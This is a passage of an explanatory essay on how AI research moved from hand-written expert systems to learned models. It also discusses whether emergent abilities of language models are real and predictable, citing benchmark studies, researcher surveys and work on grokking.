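| Difficult cases | 36, unpublished | 304, from a journal |
| Information | Supplied at the start | Revealed on request |
| Correct answer | Anywhere in a list of 25 | One final diagnosis |
| Opponent | GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 | Generalist physicians |

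Some of these differences made MAI-DxO's task harder, since it had to find the evidence and give a single answer. Its task may also have been easier because the cases were published, so the models could have memorised the answers. Nori and colleagues guarded against this by holding back the 56 most recent cases, many of which appeared after the models' training data ended, but that protection weakens with each newer model. Only a test of both systems on the same unpublished cases would show which is better.

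Newer language models would probably do better on Feldman and colleagues' cases than GPT-4 did, but perhaps by less than MAI-DxO's score suggests. In 2025 a team at Mass General Brigham tested 21 models on 29 published cases, and published the results in April 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but did poorly at listing possible diagnoses, the skill the DXplain study scored. TechTarget reports that GPT-5 and Grok 4 scored 78% on the team's overall measure, while the older Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 64%.

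### Where people still write the rules

Tax software is the plainest example of a problem that suits hand-written rules. Programs such as TurboTax apply rules that people have translated from tax law, and France's tax authority has its own programming language for the purpose. The law defines the right answer, so the legislature has already done the knowledge engineering. When it changes a tax rate for next year, a programmer can change one number, while a system that learns from examples would have no past returns under the new rate. Taxpayers with the same income must also get the same bill every time.

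Similar rules warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations and block suspicious network traffic. People no longer call most of this software AI. Communications of the ACM describes how companies renamed encoded rules "business logic" in the 1990s, and Senator notes that database systems such as Oracle absorbed rule processing as an ordinary feature. Counting only the systems that people still call AI therefore makes hand-written knowledge look less successful than it has been.

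### Whether the cases were chosen because learning won

Sutton chose chess, Go, speech and vision as his examples in 2019, when he already knew the results. The tasks of the best-known expert systems of 1985 would have given a more mixed picture. Product configuration still relies heavily on rules and constraints. In diagnosis, the two approaches scored close to each other in the direct test on unpublished cases. Learning systems also tended to come later and run on faster computers, so some of their wins are partly due to having 1997 or 2017 hardware rather than 1976 hardware.

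The tasks where learning beat expert systems also had plentiful data. Go programs generated their own, speech recognition had court records, translation had parliamentary debates, and vision had labelled photographs. Builders of expert systems seldom had anything similar. In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), a recorded meeting of the field's pioneers, Reid Smith recalled that his projects never had enough labelled examples for modern methods. Feigenbaum said that his generation had wanted "a gold bar" of packaged expertise from each doctor, whereas learning needs 100,000 grains of "gold dust". One of his medical projects had only about 215 cases, each with a doctor's explanation, so it was sensible to ask the doctor for rules.

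A clear score also helped. A game of Go has a winner and a labeled photograph has a correct answer, so a program can measure its errors millions of times without consulting a person each time. Translation had no such score, and the rule-based system stayed competitive there for longer.

Language models have since reduced the need for task-specific data. GPT-4 came within three diagnoses of DXplain when both had the laboratory results, without anyone having to collect 100,000 labelled cases for it. It learned from general text, which includes many textbooks and case reports that doctors wrote for one another.

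## Why AI researchers moved from hand-coded knowledge to learning

Learned systems had their most one-sided wins after 2010, in image recognition and Go. Researchers had started to move away from hand-written rules well before then, so those wins can't fully explain the change. Citation counts and word frequencies in research papers give rough dates for it. But in surveys, many researchers who used learned systems doubted that more of the same would be enough.

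### Citations and words

Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons spike back*, dated the change using Web of Science, a database of academic publications. In February 2018 they searched it for terms such as "expert system", "inference engine" and "logic programming", which returned 65,522 symbolic publications, and for terms such as "perceptron" and "deep learning", which returned 106,278 connectionist ones. They then compared the number of cited publications in the two collections in each period, adjusting for the overall size of the database.

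The French original, *La revanche des neurones* (2018), describes how the balance between connectionist and symbolic work shifted between 1935 and 2005. Connectionist work came first, as part of cybernetics, the mid-century study of feedback and control in machines and animals. Symbolic work dominated from the early 1960s until connectionist work clearly regained the lead in the mid-1990s, more than 15 years before AlexNet.

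These dates depend on the search terms. The symbolic list includes "minimax" and "tree search", which rely on computing power and need little expert knowledge. The 2016 article on AlphaGo has both "deep neural networks" and "tree search" in its title, so it belongs to both collections. The connectionist list leaves out most learning methods that aren't neural networks, such as the word probabilities IBM used for speech recognition. The ratio therefore shows how neural networks fared, and only roughly how learning in general did.

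A second analysis more closely reflects the distinction between rules and learning. Using 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence", Cardon and his co-authors linked the 100 most cited authors whenever papers cited them together. An algorithm then split these authors into two groups. It grouped Leo Breiman and Vladimir Vapnik, known for learning methods other than neural networks, with the connectionists. It also put critics of symbolic AI, such as Rodney Brooks and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in the same group as the symbolic researchers they had criticised.

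In *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, an article for MIT Technology Review, Hao (2019) counted the words in every abstract posted up to November 2018 in the artificial intelligence section of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers. Of the 100 most common words, "logic", "constraint" and "rule" were among those whose use fell most, while "data", "network" and "performance" were among those whose use rose most. Hao concluded that researchers had moved away from knowledge-based systems by the early 2000s. Neural networks then competed with several other learning methods and pulled ahead only after 2012.

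Hao's data start in 1993, after the boom in expert systems, and cover a fraction of the field. arXiv also has separate sections for machine learning, vision and language, so part of the change could come from authors listing more of those papers under AI as well. But her dates agree reasonably well with the citation counts, and together they suggest that researchers moved from rules to learning in the 1990s and early 2000s, and from various kinds of learning to neural networks in the 2010s.

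Hao also suggested that the era of deep learning might soon end. She and the computer scientist Pedro Domingos reasoned that a different technique had dominated each decade, with knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks (which link events by their probabilities) in the 1990s, Vapnik's support vector machines in the 2000s and neural networks in the 2010s. Nearly eight years later, the leading AI systems are still deep neural networks. Half a dozen decades were too few to establish a pattern. The last two changes were also largely within machine learning, so even if the pattern had held, it would have given little reason to expect a return to hand-written rules.

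### What researchers said they believed

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to handle human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements and predicted how many of their colleagues would agree with each.

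One statement was a strong version of Sutton's bitter lesson: given the computation and data that could exist this century, "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would be enough to practically solve any important real-world problem in NLP. Respondents predicted on average that 47% would agree, but 17% did, the largest such gap in the survey. They also underestimated support for built-in structure. Half thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, and 51% thought that some would require strong assumptions designed by experts.

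The 17% probably understates faith in scaling, because someone who expected existing techniques to solve nearly every problem, but not all, would still have had to disagree. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The survey was answered by 327 people, about 5% of those who had published enough recent NLP papers to qualify. Nearly three-quarters worked in academia, and 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter.

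The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked a similar question in a survey of a broader group (AAAI, 2025), which received 475 responses, 67% of them from academia and 19% from corporate research. Of those who answered the question on AGI, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce it. "Current approaches" covers more than language models. Fortune (2025) contrasted this result with the optimism of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, and noted that optimistic predictions help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on hardware and energy.

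Another AAAI question asked what minimum percentage of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, and 61.8% said at least half. Slightly more than half of the sample answered the questions on reasoning, so the 61.8% was about 160 people, most of whom worked on related topics. The question is also hard to interpret, since Claude Code might count as largely symbolic by lines of code but almost entirely neural by amount of arithmetic.

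Surveys in 2026 have mostly asked about other topics. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel asked in April and May what would enable or block AGI, but the published highlights are about dates and social effects. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI.

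*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes experts as divided over whether scaling will keep delivering gains and whether those gains would be enough for general intelligence. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, a long-running Stanford study concluded in November that scaling was reaching its limits. However, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* records that the longest time horizon on METR's benchmark, at an 80% success rate, rose that spring from 1.5 hours in April to just over three hours in May, though this doesn't show how much of the gain came from scaling.

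### The cost of extracting knowledge

According to Hao, researchers made the first move, from hand-coded knowledge to learning, because they found that knowledge-based systems needed too many rules to do anything useful. This fits what happened with XCON, whose maintainers changed about half its rules every year, and Cyc, which took about ten times the planned labour. By the late 1990s, learning also produced better results in speech recognition. In translation, the two approaches still performed similarly, so performance alone doesn't explain why researchers in that field changed methods when they did.

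Cardon and colleagues are wary of explanations that rest on one approach being more valid than another. They describe a controversy in which researchers redefined what they were trying to build, so that the machine produces the program instead of people supplying it. This is a useful description of the change, but it does little to explain why the newer design attracted so many people. Results on shared tests explain more of its appeal, at least from 2012 onwards.

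The anthropologist Diana Forsythe looked at why rules were so hard to collect. She observed expert-system laboratories in the United States in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and "Engineering Knowledge" (1993) describes how their staff thought about expertise. Knowledge engineers tended to treat knowledge as something explicit in an individual's head that they could extract. They usually relied on interviews, often with a single expert, and seldom watched experts at work. Forsythe, like most anthropologists, thought that what people say they do differs from what they do, and that much expertise is tacit or depends on colleagues and surroundings.

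Suppose a doctor tells an interviewer that she prescribes according to the laboratory report. She may also ask a nurse how the patient looked overnight, but never think to mention it. A program built from the interview would lack that step, and nobody would notice until it gave bad advice. Forsythe attributes the brittleness of expert systems partly to how engineers collected knowledge, as well as to how little they had.

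Better fieldwork seems unlikely to have saved expert systems, because months of observation would have made each rule even more expensive. Learning from examples avoids part of the problem, since an expert can label a case correctly without being able to explain how. But a label can also leave out the context that shaped the expert's judgment, so Forsythe's criticism applies to some training data too.

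### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher then at Google, argued in "The Hardware Lottery" (2020) that research ideas can win because they suit the available hardware and software, whether or not they are better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had worked out the key ingredients of deep learning by the end of the 1980s, but the networks didn't dominate until more than two decades later.

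Ordinary processors of the time were good at running a program one step at a time. A neural network repeats the same multiplications and additions a vast number of times, and many of them can be done at once. Graphics chips do this well because drawing a video game means repeating the same arithmetic for every pixel. In 2012 a Google team trained a network with a billion connections on 16,000 processor cores. A year later Adam Coates and colleagues trained one of similar size on three machines with graphics chips. A rule-based program gains much less from such chips because it mostly checks conditions and jumps to whichever rule applies next.

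An anonymous French vision researcher, whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed in 2018, described the conference session at which AlexNet's result became public. By his account, Fei-Fei Li, who had led ImageNet's creation, asked Yann LeCun whether networks like AlexNet were fundamentally different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and LeCun replied that they were exactly the same. He was exaggerating, since AlexNet used some newer training techniques, but its main design was old. Faster chips and ImageNet's photographs had made that design work.

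Sutton and Hooker agree that computation did much to determine which methods succeeded, but they draw different lessons. Sutton treats cheaper computation as a general trend that any good method should exploit. Hooker argues that computation became cheap mainly for certain operations, so methods that needed other operations were never fairly tested. If she is right, the success of neural networks is weaker evidence that they are the best way to learn.

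Her argument works better for the second move than for the first. Graphics chips became easy to program for general purposes around 2007, long after speech researchers had turned to statistics. Ordinary computers and growing stores of digital text better explain that earlier change. Symbolic AI also had favourable hardware at least once. In the 1980s several companies sold "Lisp machines", computers designed for the main programming language of symbolic AI, and Japan's government paid for machines specialised in logic. Cheaper general-purpose computers overtook both, though the result could be different with today's chip budgets.

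The advantage now reinforces itself because companies design chips specifically for neural networks. These chips make the networks cheaper to train, which gives researchers another reason to use them.

### Benchmarks, money and newcomers

Shared benchmarks made it easier for an unpopular method to win because every team was given the same task and scored in the same way. A French researcher remembered AlexNet's team as outsiders who knew little about computer vision. Specialists objected that the approach would fail at other tasks, but their objections did not affect its score.

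Benchmarks also changed what counted as good research. The same researcher said that his colleagues valued knowing why each part of a system was there, and that ten years of careful tuning had lost to a large black box. Accuracy scores don't measure explanations, so a program like MYCIN would have earned no credit for its answers to WHY and HOW. Scoring accuracy alone favours learned systems wherever people care about both accuracy and reasons. In an AAAI survey, 75% of respondents to the evaluation questions thought a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems was holding research back.

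Many academics attribute the move to industry money. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, 82% of respondents expected industry to produce the most cited papers of the next decade, and 74% thought private firms had too much influence over the field (82% of academics and 58% of respondents in industry). Companies own most of the hardware for training large models, so they can decide which experiments happen at that scale.

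Money can't easily explain how the change began, though. Heavy investment in expert systems in the 1980s did not prevent their decline, and large companies invested in deep learning mostly after the results of 2012. Their spending has probably made neural networks' lead bigger and longer-lasting than results alone would have, especially by drawing researchers away from other methods.

The growth of the field seems a more likely explanation for the rush to neural networks after 2012 than the retirement of older researchers, because newcomers can change the majority in an expanding field without anyone changing their mind. Max Planck thought that new scientific ideas win mainly because their opponents die and a new generation grows up with them, but that process looks too slow to account for this shift. About half of the NLP researchers in the 2022 survey had published their first paper in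 the field in 2015 or later, when neural networks were already taking over. Yet half of the respondents still expected some problems to require explicit linguistic structure, so joining a field dominated by neural networks evidently didn't persuade everyone that networks were sufficient.

### The perceptron controversy

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the simple networks that Frank Rosenblatt had developed. In the usual history of neural networks, they proved that such networks could not do basic tasks, and research stopped until the 1980s.

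The best-known limitation is that a simple perceptron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, cannot output 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. It multiplies the inputs by weights w1 and w2, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold t.

- When both inputs are 0, the sum is 0 and the output should be 0, so t must be at least 0.
- When only one input is 1, the output should be 1, so w1 and w2 must each be greater than t.
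- When both inputs are 1, the sum is w1 + w2. This is greater than 2t, and therefore greater than t, so the perceptron outputs 1 when it should output 0.

No choice of weights avoids the contradiction. A network with a middle layer can do the task. One middle unit turns on when at least one input is 1, another turns on when both are, and the output unit turns on when the first is on and the second is off.

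The sociologist Mikel Olazaran examined the episode in "A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy" (1996) and found that researchers at the time could reasonably disagree about what the proofs meant. People already knew that extra layers could overcome such limits, but lacked a good way to train them. Minsky and Papert suspected, but did not prove, that the extension to more layers would be "sterile". Olazaran argues that the proofs came to look final because symbolic AI was becoming established, with its own funding and positions to defend.

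When interest in neural networks revived in the 1980s, their supporters presented the same proofs as a narrow result about one-layer networks, and said that a training method called backpropagation had overcome those networks' limits. Each side told the history in a way that made its own programme look like the natural next step.

Counts by Cardon and colleagues show connectionist work ahead of symbolic work from the mid-1990s, although neural networks were less popular among vision specialists than those counts suggest. This fits poorly with the popular story that researchers ignored neural networks for decades until AlexNet vindicated them in 2012. Both that story and Sutton's account of the 1970s speech contest make the record look more one-sided than it was, but these errors don't overturn Sutton's conclusion.

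### How far popularity is evidence

A method's popularity is better evidence of its merit when people choose independently. Suppose 101 researchers each have a 60% chance of choosing the better of two methods. If each decides alone, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If one person decides and the other 100 copy, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, even though the vote is unanimous.

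AI researchers are somewhere between these extremes. Michael and colleagues warn that people early in their careers may avoid a topic they consider important because they think the field doesn't value it. If many people do this, an approach can attract much more work than its support would justify. Respondents in 2022 thought scaling had almost three times as many supporters as it did. Beichen Lu and colleagues studied computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 and found signs that major AI breakthroughs draw researchers towards the winning approach and reduce the variety of ideas available for the next one (October 2026 preprint, described in Popular AI, 2026, *Study of 7.2 million papers*). Popular AI notes that this doesn't show that current methods have reached a technical limit.

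Judging by citation counts, the majority view in AI has switched between hand-coded knowledge and learning twice since the 1950s. The earlier preference for hand-coded knowledge may have been reasonable, given how little data most projects had. A method's popularity is evidence about what works with the data and machines available at the time, and both can change.

The move to learning is fairly good evidence that learning is now the more productive source of knowledge where data is plentiful. Thousands of teams had tried the alternatives, and companies would have had a strong commercial reason to return to rules if rules had worked better. The move is much weaker evidence that scale is enough, because most of the people surveyed in 2022 and 2025 doubted this even though they worked in a field dominated by learned systems. Their doubts are not decisive either, because they were judging scaling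 mainly from other people's results. Most of them worked at universities, which can rarely afford to train the largest models.

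## Whether new abilities appear suddenly and can be predicted

Current models still fail at some tasks, which is one reason to doubt that scale is enough. If scores usually rise gradually as models grow, a score that stays at chance suggests that the method lacks something. But if abilities can appear suddenly, the next model may succeed where every earlier one failed, so past failures are weaker evidence against scale.

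Even the largest version of GPT-3, given one example, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was the model's design, which processes text in only one direction, and suggested training a model of similar size that could use the words on both sides of a given word. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that this change was unnecessary, because Google's PaLM beat chance with a one-directional design at 540 billion parameters, about three times GPT-3's size.

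### Abilities that smaller models lacked

The current argument about emergent abilities began with a paper by Wei and colleagues, which defined them as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. McKenzie puts its citations at more than 5,500. Wei and colleagues plotted scores on eight tasks against training compute, using results from five families of models (GPT-3, LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM). In each case, the scores stayed near chance as compute grew, then rose well above chance.

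One of the tasks mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. Scores for GPT-3 models stayed close to zero until 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute, then began to climb steeply. For LaMDA, a Google model, the climb began at 68 billion parameters and 10^23 FLOP. Wei and colleagues warn that better training data might lower the scale at which an ability appears.

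Some techniques also worked only in models above a certain size. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting only when training compute reached around 10^23 FLOP. Training models to follow instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones. A researcher who had tried either technique on a small model could reasonably have abandoned it.

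Wei and colleagues also measured models' loss on the correct answers for six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. The loss fell as models got larger, even among small models whose accuracy stayed near chance. The small models were therefore improving in a way the usual scores didn't measure, but the loss couldn't be used to predict when accuracy would start to rise.

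### How a measure can create a jump

Exact-match scoring gives credit only when every token of an answer is right. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many reported jumps in ability come from this kind of scoring, and that the models themselves improve smoothly.

If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. For a ten-token answer, the formula gives these results.

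| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens per answer | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

When the model's per-token accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95, its exact-match score rises from 11% to 60%. At 0.50, it gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it would most likely score zero on a 100-question test and appear to lack the ability.

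The same formula makes GPT-3's gains in three-digit addition look more gradual. Models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80%. If each answer has three digits, the cube roots of these scores give an accuracy per digit of about 22%, 43% and 93%. Model size roughly doubled between the first two models and doubled nearly four more times between the last two, so accuracy per digit rose by about 19 points per doubling at first and about 13 later. By this estimate, the apparent jump came from the wide gap between the sizes tested. This calculation is rough because many of the answers have four digits and mistakes in different digits are not really independent.

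Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With exact-match scoring, accuracy on the longer answers jumped. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance (the number of tokens to insert, delete or change to correct an answer), the improvement was smooth. When they generated more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact match.

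Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at published results from BIG-Bench. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities there appeared under one of two measures, either exact match or a multiple-choice score that gives a point only when the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, the jumps disappeared.

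Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose. Small image networks got steadily better at reconstructing pictures as they grew. But when the researchers counted a reconstruction as a success only if its error fell below a cut-off they had picked, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

This is strong evidence that scoring created some of the reported jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that scoring created all of them, and they say language models may still have emergent abilities. Edit distance is also a doubtful measure of arithmetic. If the right answer is 5,821, then 4,821 and 5,822 count as equally close, and a model can earn partial credit by learning which digits are common in sums without learning to add.

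### When only the whole answer is useful

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure people care about is often all-or-nothing. A prescription with the right drug but the wrong dose can harm the patient, and a program with one faulty line may not run at all. For these tasks, a jump in usefulness is real even if the model's accuracy per token rose smoothly.

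Long tasks make the effect stronger. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such jobs. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% per step raises that to 90%, so a gain of less than one percentage point per step would let a model that usually failed finish most jobs.

Someone tracking accuracy per step could have predicted this jump by extending the smooth curve and raising the projected accuracy to the hundredth power. That works when a task has a known number of steps and a way of checking each one. It is much harder for a task like finding the fault in a large program, where many routes lead to success and a good agent notices its own mistakes and goes back. By Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, a smooth measure may exist, but it is useful as a warning only if somebody finds it before the jump.

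### Thresholds in the training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps in performance that remained when it was measured differently. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared the models' loss with their scores on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

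On eight of the sets, such as general-knowledge questions and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were harder, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. These four were exam questions in English (MMLU) and Chinese (C-Eval), and mathematical word problems (GSM8K) in both languages. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this text and this way of dividing it into tokens, but it is striking that such different tests shared it.

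Du and colleagues checked the two exams with smoother measures. The probability that the models gave to the right option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, which is the sum of the squared errors (lower is better), did improve earlier, but it can improve even when a model gets no better at identifying the right option. If a model gives 25% to the right one of four options and 75% to a wrong one, its Brier score is 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125. If it spreads its probability evenly, the score falls to 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 because the model is less overconfident, although the right option still gets 25%. This may explain part of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found in LaMDA.

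Snell and colleagues also found that results on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice test, still showed thresholds under a probability-based measure. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation therefore seems to fit many cases of exact-match scoring better than it fits these exams.

Du and colleagues' results also show that a model's size is a poor guide to its abilities. Meta's LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU despite using less compute, because its developers trained it on more and better-filtered text. Scaling laws can predict when a model will reach a given loss, so a forecaster who knew that an ability appears at a loss of 2.2 could work out how much compute it needs. So far, however, people have learned such thresholds by watching a model cross them.

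### Forecasts from other models and other tasks

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) predicted abilities without training any models. They collected the benchmark scores of 77 public models from 21 families and looked for a few underlying scores that would account for most of the differences. One, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, which mostly reflected reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%. Within each family, the main score rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, although some families scored higher than others for the same compute.

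They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating these scores to each ability they wanted to predict, using 47 weaker models, and checked the result on 30 stronger ones. Four of the test tasks came from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words, and answering questions in Persian. With so many models, the jumps turned into smooth, steep curves. In many cases Ruan and colleagues could forecast the rise from models that scored barely above chance.

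The team published its forecasts in May 2024 and tested them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The forecasts held up well. Because the team published them beforehand, it could not adjust the curves to fit the results, which makes this better evidence than most work on the subject.

The method is more useful for showing how abilities are related than for predicting when they will appear. Predicting whether a new model can unscramble words requires its scores on other benchmarks, so the model usually has to exist already. Predictions from training compute alone were much worse, because some developers use compute more efficiently than others. The method also requires at least a few models that have begun to do the task.

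Snell and colleagues tackled the harder case, in which every available model is still at chance. They found that fine-tuning, which here means extra training on examples of one task, makes an ability appear in weaker models than prompting does, and that more examples move the threshold further. This gives a way to forecast. They fine-tuned a weak model on different amounts of data, recorded the loss at which the ability appeared each time, and fitted this formula:

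E = k × (log D)^α + C

E is the loss at which the ability appears, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are fitted constants. Setting D to the small number of examples that would fit in a prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

Researchers used only saved versions of a model with 3 billion parameters to predict when models with 7 and 13 billion would start to succeed on four tests. The forecasts worked for models trained with up to 4.3 times as much compute on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only 2.3 times on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgment, and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. If developers quadrupled their compute every year, the longest-range forecast would give about a year's warning.

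Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss, which is fairly generous. Models with 3 and 13 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens would differ in loss by only about that much, according to the corrected version of Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law. This comparison is rough because the constants come from other models. Many forecasts were much closer than 0.1. But larger models had already passed all four tests, so the team knew there was a threshold to find.

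Snell and colleagues also made one forecast they couldn't check, about a difficult programming test called APPS. Llama 2 models solved almost none of its problems, even at 70 billion parameters. The researchers estimated that the same kind of model, trained on the same data, would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion.

### The role of luck

Most comparisons of model sizes use one model of each size, because training is expensive. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that this can mislead. It describes training many small models that differed only in their random starting values, and testing whether they could add numbers longer than those in their training examples. Some models largely succeeded, others largely failed, and few fell in between.

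The clusters remained when performance was measured continuously, by the model's loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, so the scoring cut-off did not create them. The average over many models could still rise smoothly with size if larger models were more likely to fall in the successful cluster. But a laboratory that trains one model of each size might see a sudden jump, and another laboratory using the same design might see it at a different size.

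A much smaller study, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025), followed a single model with 3.6 million parameters as it learned to write Shakespeare letter by letter. The mix of real and invented words in its output shifted abruptly early in training, but the loss curve did not show the shift. One tiny model is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the idea that an average like the loss can hide a change in a particular skill.

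*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that combining easy and hard questions in one score can also create an apparent threshold. It recommends checking whether a jump still appears with different measures, question sets and prompts, and whether something inside the model changed too.

### A jump explained from the inside

Researchers have managed that last check most fully for modular addition, which is addition on a circle. If the circle has 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112, the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small network, similar in design to a language model, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

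The network soon got every training sum right but almost all unseen sums wrong, so it had memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums shot up to nearly 100%. Steinhardt gave this delayed success, called grokking, as an example of qualitative change.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network did the sums. It turned each number into an angle, like a position on a clock face, and combined the two angles to get the angle for the total. It then scored each possible answer c using cos(w(a + b − c)), where a and b are the two numbers and w sets how far one step moves around the circle. The cosine is 1, its maximum, when c is the right answer.

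A single clock could not reliably separate the right answer from the one next to it. If each step moved 1/113 of the way round, the right answer would score 1 and the next one 0.998. The network therefore used five clocks, on which one step moved 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 positions out of 113, respectively. If the clocks have equal weights, the right answer scores 1 on each, for a total of 5. The answer next to it scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, for a total of about −2.

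Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's computation. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly.

Once the researchers knew the method, they looked for it in earlier versions of the network by measuring how well each version did using only the five frequencies, and how well it did without them. Both measures changed gradually, starting well before the test score moved. The network first memorised its examples, then slowly built the clock method alongside the memorised answers. Training also included a steady pressure towards smaller parameters, which eventually removed the memorised answers. The test score jumped during that removal, after the network had built the clock method. Without the pressure, grokking did not occur.

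A later paper, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), gives a mathematical theory of how even simpler networks arrive at these frequencies and why generalisation comes late. *Where Grokking Happens* (2026) reports that, in the small networks it examined, the jump reworked an existing circuit spread across the network, with no switch from one module to another. It also reports that a rule that worked for some versions of the task failed when the size of the circle changed.

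Nanda and colleagues' result is the clearest demonstration that a sudden jump in a score can have a gradual cause. Their method has a serious drawback as a warning system, because they found the right measure by analyzing a network that had already learned the task. The jump also came from training the network for longer while its size stayed the same. Language models learn many things at once, and most of them have a less simple structure than modular addition.

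### Compression as a test of emergence

Krakauer and colleagues think researchers should have this kind of internal evidence before they use the word "emergent". They use the word in its older sense, in which a much shorter description can replace the details of a system's parts and still predict what the system does. For a language model, they want evidence that the network has formed compressed internal representations and uses them to do the task.

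Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two ways that order can arise. In "knowledge-out" emergence, it results from parts that follow a few simple rules, as when water molecules form waves without being trained to. "Knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, extract structure from a complicated environment. Training adjusts all of a language model's parameters to fit text that already contains a great deal of human knowledge. The more fully that text demonstrates an ability, the less surprising it is that the model acquires it, and the more training resembles programming by example.

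That argument supports part of the expert-systems view, since if it is right, a model's abilities come from what people wrote. It doesn't mean anyone knew in advance which abilities a model would pick up from the text, or how large the model would have to be.

A jump on MMLU is weak evidence of emergence by Krakauer and colleagues' standard, because the score doesn't measure what happened inside the model. The modular addition network seems to come much closer to meeting that standard. It uses five frequencies in place of a table of 12,769 answers, and removing them destroys the ability. Krakauer and colleagues judge the evidence for large language models to be provocative but incomplete. They also separate emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence, by which they mean solving many different problems with a few compact ideas. A calculator, for example, has many capabilities but is not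 considered intelligent.

Havlík (2025) takes the opposite position in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* He argues that these abilities are emergent in the same sense as complex phenomena in physics and biology, because they belong to the network as a whole and nobody can derive them from its individual neurons. He thinks people debating measures and loss thresholds overlook this. He also stresses that changing one of a network's starting weights by about 10^-10 can affect the result as much as starting again with new random weights.

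This sensitivity makes the details of a network unpredictable, but the overall result can still be regular, just as a tiny disturbance can change next month's weather without changing the average temperature in July. Du and colleagues' models of different sizes had different parameters but got the same scores at the same loss. The clusters in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* support Havlík better, because the starting values there affected which ability a model ended up with.

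### What developers can forecast

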